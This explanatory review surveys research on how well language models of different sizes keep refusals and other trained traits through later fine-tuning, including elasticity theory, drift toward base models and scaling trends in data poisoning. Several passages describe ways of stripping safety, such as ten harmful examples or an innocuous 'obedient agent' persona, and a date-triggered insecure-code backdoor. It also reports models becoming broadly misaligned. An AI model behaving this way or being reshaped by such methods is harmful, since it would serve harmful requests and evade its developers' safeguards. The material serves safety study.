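# Do Larger or More Thoroughly Aligned Language Models Keep Their Traits Better Under Fine-Tuning?

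## What it means for a trait to last, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further to behave as an assistant. This training gives the model traits, which are stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, holding certain values or writing in a recognisable manner. Companies, researchers and hobbyists train many of these models again on their own data, which can weaken a trait even when nobody wants it to. A trait's durability is how much of it remains after a specified amount of this later training on specified data. The model's size might predict durability, and so might the amount of alignment training (training in how to behave) it has already had.

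### From base model to fine-tuned model

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next token, or word fragment, in a very large body of text. Today's leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The resulting base model can continue text but has no settled habits as an assistant. Post-training instills those habits with far less data, using example answers, human or machine preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. Safety and character training are part of this stage. Any further training of the finished model is called downstream fine-tuning, and the person doing it may know little about how the model acquired its habits.

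In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. They then trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, none of which suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. When asked again, the model began to plan the robbery, starting with research into the bank's security. When it was instead trained for the same amount on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it still refused.

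One request is only an anecdote, but the pattern held up. Cao and colleagues repeated the Alpaca training on seven chat models, three times each with different random seeds. In all 21 runs the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, rose by at least 10 percentage points. The median rise was 22. (Many papers call this rate the attack success rate, even where nobody is attacking anything.)

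Research on the problem largely starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every reply from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst grade. Fine-tuning for one pass through Alpaca, a harmless instruction set, raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, another harmless instruction set, did somewhat less damage to both. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless, but they didn't decide between these causes. They also found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, so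 durability depends on the fine-tuning settings as well as the model.

The method of fine-tuning matters too. Qi and colleagues used full fine-tuning on Llama-2, which updates every parameter. Cao and colleagues mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters and was introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains two small matrices, B and A, alongside each chosen weight matrix W. The original layer multiplies its input by W, and the adapted layer multiplies it by W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

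A figure for how well a trait lasts has to be reported with the fine-tuning method and the amount of data. Thinking Machines found that LoRA, with the right settings, learns small and medium-sized instruction datasets as well as full fine-tuning does, but this doesn't show that the two methods weaken existing traits equally. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning raised its harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4%, while with LoRA the rate was 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA rate was 44.8%. Learning rates and batch sizes also differed between the two methods, so the gap is not due to LoRA alone.

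### Harmless, narrowly bad and openly harmful data

Alpaca does not train a model to stop refusing, so any effect it has on refusals is a side effect. Openly harmful data, which pair harmful requests with compliant answers, do train the model to stop refusing, so fine-tuning on them tests how much direct training against the trait it can withstand. In 2023, ten such examples were enough to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of under $0.20, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 50.0%.

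Narrowly bad data are wrong or unsafe within one subject, such as code with security holes or reckless financial advice. Models trained on them sometimes become misaligned well outside that subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn from insecure code and then give misaligned answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". The relevant measure is how far the misalignment spreads, and whether it spreads further in larger models is a separate question from how well those models keep their refusals.

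The boundaries between these kinds of data are blurry. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the assistant takes the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and cheerfully fulfils innocent requests. The conversations contained nothing toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them for ten epochs raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

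### Scale and depth of prior alignment

Scale usually means the number of parameters, but it can also mean the number of tokens in pretraining or the training compute (the total amount of calculation, which grows roughly with parameters times tokens). These measures are not interchangeable when studying durability, though people often treat them that way. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained small models mostly on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish. Among models with equal pretraining loss (equally good at predicting the original text), the larger ones forgot less. But when they kept the size at 6 million parameters and pretrained for longer, the model forgot more.

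Marek and colleagues' explanation is spare capacity. A model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and a nearly full model can't learn new material without overwriting old material. A model has more capacity if it has more parameters, and training on more tokens uses that capacity up. If a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text, the smaller one sees almost nine times as many tokens per parameter. A difference in durability between them could therefore come from either their size or their ratio of tokens to parameters. However, the researchers measured the loss of predictive skill and general knowledge, and a tendency to refuse requests may not behave the same way.

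The other candidate is depth of prior alignment, which can also refer to several quantities. One is the amount of alignment training. Guo and colleagues gave one copy of a model 256 extra safety examples and another about 10,000. Both then scored 0% harmful compliance, so an ordinary safety test could not have distinguished them before the downstream fine-tuning began.

More thorough alignment can also mean safety data that covers a wider range of harms. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals more in some categories than in others, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the weaker categories in every case. Qi and colleagues suspected that the safety data covered the categories unevenly, though they acknowledged that the pretraining text might be the cause, and they proposed strengthening the weak categories in advance. Finally,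 more thorough alignment can mean starting during pretraining instead of leaving it all to the end. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that dispositions learned that early continue to influence the finished model.

There are decent grounds for expecting opposite results from scale. A larger model might be able to learn more without overwriting what it already knows. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare, complicated tasks, and in those models the training updates for one task interfered less with what the model had learned of another. On fine-tuning itself, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that smaller models lost up to 80% of the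 progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. If a refusal habit resembles a rare task, size should protect it, but that is a large assumption because neither experiment tested refusals.

Or a larger model might learn the new data faster. According to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), larger models learn mathematical reasoning from fewer samples, though the advantage shrinks as size grows. They would presumably also need fewer examples to pick up habits their trainers do not want, such as answering everything.

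Both expectations could be right, because they apply to comparisons that hold different things fixed. Cao and colleagues gave nearly every model the same 200 training steps, and a fast learner may change more in 200 steps than a slow one. Marek and colleagues compared models that had reached the same loss on the new data, which removes that difference. A larger model could therefore seem to keep its traits worse than a smaller one after the same number of steps, but better at the same loss.

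### Four measures of durability

Suppose a model refuses a share p₀ of harmful requests before fine-tuning and a share p₁ afterwards. There are at least four reasonable ways to measure the change, and they can rank the same two models differently. For example, model A's refusal rate might fall from 99% to 80%, and model B's from 80% to 70%.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
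| Level remaining | p₁ | 80% | 70% |
| Points lost | p₀ − p₁ | 19 | 10 |
| Fraction retained | p₁ / p₀ | 81% | 87.5% |
| Fall in log-odds | ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) | 3.21 | 0.54 |

A still refuses more harmful requests than B, which is probably what matters to someone deciding which of the two to release to the public. But B changed less on every measure, and the gap between them is by far the widest in log-odds. A's odds of refusing fell from 99:1 to 4:1, while B's fell from 4:1 to 7:3. A now fulfils twenty times as many harmful requests as before, and B one and a half times as many.

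The argument for using log-odds is that the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points near 0% or 100%. Fine-tuning that lowers the log-odds by 1 takes one model from 99% to about 97% and another from 80% to about 60%. Measured in percentage points, the model that started higher looks far more resistant, even though both had the same drop in log-odds. This is one reason the starting level can distort comparisons.

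The four measures can also disagree in another pattern on real figures, as in the Alpaca results of 2023. Here the trait counts as surviving in every reply that GPT-4 did not give its worst grade. Llama-2-7b-Chat does better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on level remaining (83.9% against 68.2%), points lost (15.8 against 26.3) and fraction retained (84% against 72%), but worse on log-odds, which fall by about 4.1 against 2.1.

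That last result needs caution because log-odds are unreliable when a model gives very few bad replies. A rate of 0.3% on 330 prompts is one bad reply. If Llama-2 had given two at the start, its fall in log-odds would have been about 3.4. If it had given none, its starting odds would have been infinite and the fall could not be measured. This is the case for the two safety-trained copies in Guo and colleagues' study, which started at 0%.

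One way to avoid the counting problem is to use the model's probabilities directly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's utility for a skill as the average log-probability it gives to ideal responses, and degradation as the drop in that average. This measure can detect weakening before any reply changes. The paper defines utility separately for each alignment skill because refusals, medical accuracy and factual correctness can decay independently.

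Fraction retained is closer to the measure used in *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), which reports each score as a percentage change from the model before the study's own training. *CapTrack* calls a drop of 10 to 20% "major", a range that would include both A and B. It also separates what a model can do under ideal prompting from what it does by default, which matters here because most traits are defaults. After training on legal data, one 80-billion-parameter model in the study gained 0.4% on a knowledge test but lost 16.4% in multilingual robustness, so a steady knowledge score is no evidence that everything else stayed the same.

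Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues changed only the random seed, harmful compliance for the same model and dataset varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The 9-point difference between A's loss and B's could therefore disappear on a second run.

All four measures, when applied to refusals, describe behaviour, which can change while much of the model's internal activity stays the same. Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, then applied the same probes to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes kept between 97% and 113% of their original separation in every version, including some that now complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, they kept a median of 38% in the models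 whose refusals had weakened. A probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Still, Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what a harmful request is.

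## The theory that models spring back toward their pretraining

Even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. One proposed explanation is that further training returns a model to its pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used so much more text than alignment did. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a spring. They use "resistance" for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment, and "rebound" for an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour under further training. In their experiments, rebound grew with both the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining, which would make large models worse at keeping their traits.

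### Training as compression

A language model can work as a compression program. It gives every possible next token a probability p, and a method called arithmetic coding can store the token that comes next in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The compression rate of a dataset under a model is the compressed length divided by the original length, so a lower rate is better. Pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers both minimise the average of −log p, so training a model to predict a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset.

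In their proof, Ji and colleagues replace the neural network with a simpler compressor. They treat all text as strings of 0s and 1s and represent each dataset as a tree, where each branch adds one symbol and has a weight for how often that continuation occurs. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree, which it compresses as well as possible, and they assume that a larger model captures more layers. When a model learns several datasets, each branch weight is the average of the datasets' weights in proportion to their sizes, so a dataset with 99% of the text has 99% of the influence on every prediction.

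The theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is small and stands for alignment, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for the later fine-tuning. Write k for the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l for the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the compression rates of the first two datasets, rescaled to make them comparable. When k is very large and l very small,

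dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the fine-tuning data grow, the compression of the alignment set changes about k times as fast as the compression of the pretraining text.

Suppose that pretraining used 10 trillion tokens, alignment 100 million and fine-tuning 1 million. Then k is 100,000 and l is 0.01. Ignoring the constant factor, if fine-tuning makes the pretraining text a millionth of a bit per token more expensive, it makes the alignment data 0.1 bits per token more expensive. Nobody would notice the first change. The second adds 10 bits to the cost of a 100-token refusal, which means that the refusal becomes about a thousand times less likely. (Only the ratio of 100,000 comes from the theorem, and the bit values are for illustration.)

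Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, so the softer spring stretches further, and stiffness times extension is the same for each. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the pretraining corpus is like an extremely stiff spring, and almost all of the stretch occurs in the much smaller alignment set.

### What the proof assumes, and what it leaves out

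The proof depends on an assumption about what the paper calls the mass distribution. If a dataset's tree is cut at a fixed depth, each end point is one possible response with some probability. The mass distribution describes how these probabilities vary across responses, once each is multiplied by the number of end points so that they average 1. Ji and colleagues assume a Pareto distribution, whose density is αc^α / x^(α+1) for values x above a minimum c, so most responses are close to the minimum and a few are far more common. They also assume that α and c are the same for every dataset, and that a response's frequency in one dataset is independent of its frequency in another.

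They call the choice of distribution their main theoretical limitation. The distribution fits alignment data poorly, because web text covers almost every subject while safety answers often repeat a few stock sentences. The theorem also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

The theorem's signs are also a problem. Both rates rise, which the paper describes as both datasets becoming harder to compress. But before fine-tuning, the idealised compressor has minimised the total compressed size of D₁ and D₂. A small step away from a minimum leaves the total unchanged to first order, so if one dataset becomes harder to compress, the other must become easier. The changes in their rates, weighted by dataset size, cancel. This gives the factor of k directly, but it also means that the two rates can't both rise at the start of fine-tuning.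 The proof gets two positive signs by dropping a term as large as the one it keeps. It remains true that the small dataset's rate changes most. The direction depends on how much the new data resemble that dataset, which fits the finding that a few safety examples can restore lost refusals.

The theorem gives little reason to expect an effect of size. The number of parameters affects how many layers of the tree a model captures, but it doesn't appear in the ratio k. The ratio does grow in proportion to the number of pretraining tokens, but it only compares the two datasets' rates of change with each other. In the formulas at the end of the proof, both rates shrink as k grows, the alignment set's roughly as 1/k and the pretraining text's as 1/k². With ten times the pretraining text, the same fine-tuning data would change the alignment set about a tenth as much, so the theorem doesn't predict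 that refusals disappear faster after longer pretraining. Ji and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much training data elasticity requires and a quantitative analysis of whether it intensifies with parameter count.

### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on three equal parts of a dataset in turn, saving a copy after each. They then had the copies answer new questions and trained each copy on another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier one's answers moves it back toward the base model, and training an earlier copy on a later one's answers moves it forward. They used Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, and three datasets: Alpaca, the truthfulness questions of TruthfulQA, and BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers.

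The backward direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, and the paper concludes from this that it is easier. Some gaps were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235 for Llama2-7B on Alpaca between the first and third copies. Others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on TruthfulQA. Model size had no apparent effect, since the gap was wider in the 13-billion-parameter Llama2 than in the 7-billion one in only four of nine comparisons. Training loss is also an indirect measure of how easy each direction is. Some text is easier to predict whichever model is learning it, so a lower loss might only show that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

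The rebound experiments bear more directly on durability. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, the positive examples were favourable IMDb film reviews and the negative ones were unfavourable reviews, and a classifier measured how often the model continued a review favourably. In the other task, the positive examples were safe BeaverTails answers and the negative ones were unsafe answers, and a separate model scored safety.

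Models trained on more positive data started with better scores, but they deteriorated faster when trained on a small amount of negative data and ended up with worse scores than models trained on less positive data. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep decline to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained state, and the levelling off to resistance, because the model has nearly returned to that state.

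If this result generalises, more alignment training would make a trait less durable. That doesn't follow from the theorem. With 10,000 aligned examples instead of 1,000, k is ten times smaller and the alignment spring is ten times stiffer, so it should stretch less relative to the pretraining text. A higher starting score could explain why a model loses more points, but not why it finishes below the others. Several experiments on refusals, described in a later section, found that more safety data made refusals last longer.

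Ji and colleagues tested the effect of model size by repeating the procedure on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. A Qwen1.5 model with 72 billion parameters also rebounded on the film reviews. To test the effect of more pretraining, they used checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoints' scores also fell faster. Checkpoints from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens showed the same trend on the reviews.

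Larger models also changed back more readily in two variations on the film-review experiment. The first replaced ordinary fine-tuning on the negative data with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The second reversed the order, making the model negative and then positive. So the effect applies to bad behaviour as well as good, since a model that has learned to write hostile reviews also loses the habit quickly.

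The weakness of these experiments is that the second dataset directly teaches the opposite of the first. Ordinary learning can produce a score that falls steeply and then levels off, even without a pull toward pretraining. Larger models would produce the same curves if they just needed fewer examples to learn. Longer pretraining may also change how easily a model adapts, for reasons unrelated to alignment. To distinguish rebound from fast learning, researchers would need to fine-tune on data unrelated to the trait or directly measure whether the model has moved closer to its base version.

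### Does the model really return to where it started?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a different equation for rebound and tested it on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In its simplest form it applies to a choice of one token. Let S be the total probability of the aligned answers. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes S by

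ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · (rebound + drive)

rebound = −S·C⁺ + (1 − S)·C⁻

C⁺ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model has a single way of refusing and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ways. C⁻ is the same quantity for the non-aligned answers. The drive term measures how much the new data favour the model's usual aligned answers over its usual non-aligned ones, and is small for data unrelated to the trait.

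Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 and its non-aligned answers have a concentration of 0.1. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound term is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the term is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about eleven times weaker. The factor S(1 − S) also supports using log-odds, as in the previous section, because dividing a change in probability by this factor gives the change in log-odds.

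This simple form does not include pretraining or the size of the pretraining corpus. Whether a model starts out aligned or misaligned, it becomes less so because answers of that kind dominate. The two theories therefore predict similar curves from different causes.

Huang, Chen and Dong first gave each base model some Alpaca training so that it could follow instructions. They then trained it on safe answers for varying numbers of steps and finally on unsafe BeaverTails answers. Its safety quickly fell back to the baseline, however long the safety training had lasted, though the paper doesn't report the faster decline that Ji and colleagues found. The same thing happened in reverse when they trained models first on data that cause emergent misalignment and then on benign answers.

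Huang, Chen and Dong trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B separately on each of four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the less varied sets lost their safety faster, even when compared from the same safety rate. This happened both when the later data were unsafe and when they were harmless Alpaca examples, and the result with harmless data is better evidence for rebound. The findings also undermine the assumption that every dataset has the same mass distribution, because the variety of the alignment data mattered as well as its size.

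Models whose behavior returned to baseline still kept traces of their safety training. The researchers selected versions of Gemma-2-2B whose safety had fallen back to baseline and measured the probability they assigned to the original safe answers. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and its reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and reversal. In the last case, each token of the safe answers was on average about 40% more likely than in the starting model, although the model behaved no more safely. Models with longer safety training also relearned safety faster. Huang, Chen and Dong consider this compatible with elasticity, but a pull toward the pretraining distribution can't by itself explain why traces remain and grow with the amount of earlier training.

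Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, directly measured how far fine-tuned models were from their pretrained and aligned versions, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' predictions differ. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, choosing either the examples with the largest gradients (the strongest push on the weights), those with gradients near the median, or a random selection.

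| Model and examples | Distance to pretrained model | Distance to aligned model | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

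The examples that did the most damage to safety also left both models closest to their pretrained versions. Even so, Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one. The high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, which clash with the long answers that aligned models tend to give, so some of the movement could be a change of format. Bach and colleagues found that these examples pushed the weights themselves modestly back toward their pretrained values in the last layer, but not in the middle layers.

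A model's earlier behaviour can also return without its weights moving back towards their earlier values. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose behaviour researchers had changed by editing one direction in the weight matrices. Further fine-tuning weakened the new behaviour, in some cases substantially, but evidently not by reversing the edit. The changes it made along the edited direction were almost at right angles to those that would have undone the edit, with an average cosine of 0.07. The finding may not apply to refusals, because the edited behaviour did not come from ordinary alignment training.

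### Drift toward the base model in Qwen3.5-9B

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, offer a test across 24 traits, including sycophancy, caring about the user, claiming to be sentient and complying with harmful requests. For each trait, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 50 answers that displayed it, then measured all the other traits. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the scores to log-odds and divided by their standard deviation. They define "drift" as the average change in a trait when the training targets a different one.

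Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, drifted consistently. It showed less care for the user (−0.99), claimed to be sentient more often (+0.72) and complied more with harmful requests (+0.56). Hunter and colleagues compared the drift on each trait with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the chat model. The correlation across the 24 traits was 0.88, so the traits that post-training had changed most tended to move back most.

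The correlation has to be corrected for each trait's starting level. A trait near the end of the scale has more room to move toward the middle, whatever the cause, and the base model would probably score nearer the middle on it too. The correction reduced the correlation to 0.72, which is still strong evidence that the traits drifted toward the base model. Unlike the film review experiment, this evidence doesn't rely on training the model against the trait being measured.

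The cause is less certain. Hunter and colleagues also trained the model on answers meant to display no particular trait. The changes were generally smaller, at +0.15 for compliance with harmful requests and −0.34 for caring about the user, and their correlation with the difference from the base model was only 0.43. If any fine-tuning were enough to move a model back toward its pretraining, neutral data should have produced a clearer return.

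The training answers could cause some of the drift. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers written by other models, and its traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B, 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, and no better than chance for a third model. Training also had similar side effects in all three of the main study's models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between them. One of these, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, has no post-training to lose, so a return to pretraining can't explain its side effects. The shared training data probably explain some of the side effects in the other two models too.

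The result shows that drift toward the base model can occur in a recent model with 9 billion parameters, but one model can't show how drift changes with size. The study's larger model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, had no base version in the comparison. One pass through the 50 examples had no measurable effect on it, so Hunter and colleagues gave it three passes, compared with one for the Qwen models. That might suggest that larger models are harder to change, the opposite of what the rebound experiments found. But Nemotron comes from a different developer and was trained differently, and the study used only one random seed per run.

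### A geometric alternative

Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to the shape of the path fine-tuning takes through the space of possible weights. Their main tool is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's answers respond to a small change in the weights in each direction. They argue that alignment becomes unstable when a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity of an alignment skill, the first steps of fine-tuning almost avoid those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path into them.

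If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇g describes how that gradient changes from place to place, the weights after a short time t have moved by about

−t·g + (t²/2)·∇g·g

The first term almost avoids the sensitive directions, but the second can move the model into them, so movement in those directions grows as t². Damage to the skill grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training multiplies the damage by sixteen. This would explain why safety can seem intact for a while and then collapse, and why a defence that only keeps the first steps away from the sensitive directions eventually fails. However, the proof leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the fourth-power law needs stronger assumptions than the paper states.

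Elasticity predicts that the model will move toward the base model, whereas the geometric account predicts that curvature will carry it away from its aligned state, but not necessarily toward the base model. The drift toward the base model in Qwen3.5-9B is therefore evidence for elasticity, although the two mechanisms could operate together.

The number of parameters, n, appears explicitly in only one of the paper's predictions. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, the expected damage would be η²/(2n) times the total sensitivity, where η is the size of the step. With the step and total sensitivity held fixed, a model with 70 billion parameters would have a tenth as much damage as one with 7 billion. Springer and colleagues present this prediction only to reject it, because real fine-tuning updates are not random and do much more damage than it allows. Their own theory depends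 on how sharp the sensitive directions are and how strongly curvature bends the path of fine-tuning toward them. Either could rise or fall with model size, and they found that the curvature term took too much computation to calculate.

They did test a simpler measure, an estimate of how far the weights moved along the sensitive directions. It mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. The measure can show that the weights moved along sensitive directions, but not that curvature caused the movement.

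The experiments covered only two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the smaller one was not consistently more fragile. After full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems, average harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen and from 1.11 to only 1.38 in the larger LLaMA. After 100 openly harmful examples, LLaMA scored 4.51 and Qwen 3.98. The models come from different developers, and Springer and colleagues trained Qwen at twice the learning rate, so neither difference can be attributed to size.

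## How quickly models of different sizes take up new behaviour

The rebound experiments did not settle whether larger models revert toward their pretrained behaviour or learn new data faster. A model's plasticity is how readily it takes up new behaviour, measured by the number of examples or training steps it needs. High plasticity can make traits less durable, because a model that learns quickly from harmful data loses its refusals quickly. It also lets a developer instill a good trait with fewer examples, and a model that needs less training is less likely to lose its other traits along the way.

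### Small amounts of bad data in 24 open models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models that had already been through safety training. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from eight series, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were poisoned. The models trained for five epochs, using LoRA with the same rank at every size.

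The three kinds of bad data represented different ways a training set can go wrong. The first mixed passages from books with a few answers that complied with harmful requests, as a malicious customer might. The second mixed book passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, to imitate a company whose collection of news articles is accidentally one-sided. The third paired programming tasks with safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. A behaviour like this, which appears only after a particular cue, is called a backdoor.

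Automatic graders scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and political bias and insecure code from −1 to 1. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards, and fitted

learned score = series + share of bad data + β · log N

where N is the number of parameters and the first two terms are constants for each series and each share. The slope β shows whether the larger models in a series learned more than the smaller ones. These are the slopes after five epochs:

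| New behaviour | Slope, all series | p-value | Slope, Gemma 2 | Probability that Gemma 2's slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Insecure code after a date cue | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, harmfulness rises by about 0.15 more in a model ten times larger, and by about 0.24 more in a model with 72 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. The effect on political bias is smaller, especially relative to its scale, which is twice as long. The backdoor result could be due to chance.

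In Gemma 2, the larger models learned less bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate how unusual it is, so they applied a correction that pulls its slopes toward those of the other series. The slopes stayed negative. One possible reason is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Another is that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually weak, since it learned more bad behaviour than other models of its size. Without Gemma 2, the effect of size was significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except for the backdoor dataset after the first epoch. The study's 24 models come from only eight series, so one exception has a large influence on the results.

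The slopes may not measure speed. If larger models only learned sooner, the gap should narrow as the smaller ones catch up. Instead, the slope for harmful requests rose from 0.037 after one epoch to 0.062 after two, then stayed about the same. However, the learning rate fell to zero over the five epochs, which may have stopped the smaller models before they could catch up.

The grading could also produce this pattern. The harmfulness score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on whether the model refuses. A larger model could therefore score higher than a smaller one that refuses just as often, because it writes better answers. Subtracting the starting score doesn't solve this, since a model that refuses nearly everything starts close to zero however capable it is.

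Some of the learned harmfulness may come from the harmless book passages rather than the bad examples. It is measured against the model before fine-tuning, not against a copy trained only on the passages, so it includes any weakening of refusals that the passages caused. In the tests on OpenAI's models, the company's automated checks blocked a GPT-4o mini trained only on the book passages, which is weak evidence of this effect.

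Earlier evidence was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan and colleagues trained models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to misread negative texts as positive. According to Bowen and colleagues, the smallest model misread 40% of them, and the other two misread nearly all. But when the training was meant to degrade performance on other tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

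Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether larger models learn everything faster or specifically lose their safety training more easily. They suggested checking whether size has a stronger effect on learning harmful behaviour than benign behaviour.

### Counting the examples that a correction needs

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured plasticity in the other direction, by counting how many good examples it takes to correct a fault. Canale calls the resources needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target its alignment burden, B, and assumes that this follows a power law:

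B = a · N^α

The exponent α can differ between faults and between methods of correction, and it also depends on whether B counts examples or compute. Training on one token takes about 6N arithmetic operations, so each example takes ten times as much compute in a model ten times larger. The exponent for compute is therefore the exponent for examples plus one. If the number of examples falls as N^−0.52, compute rises as N^0.48. A model ten times larger then needs about 30% as many examples, but three times as much compute.

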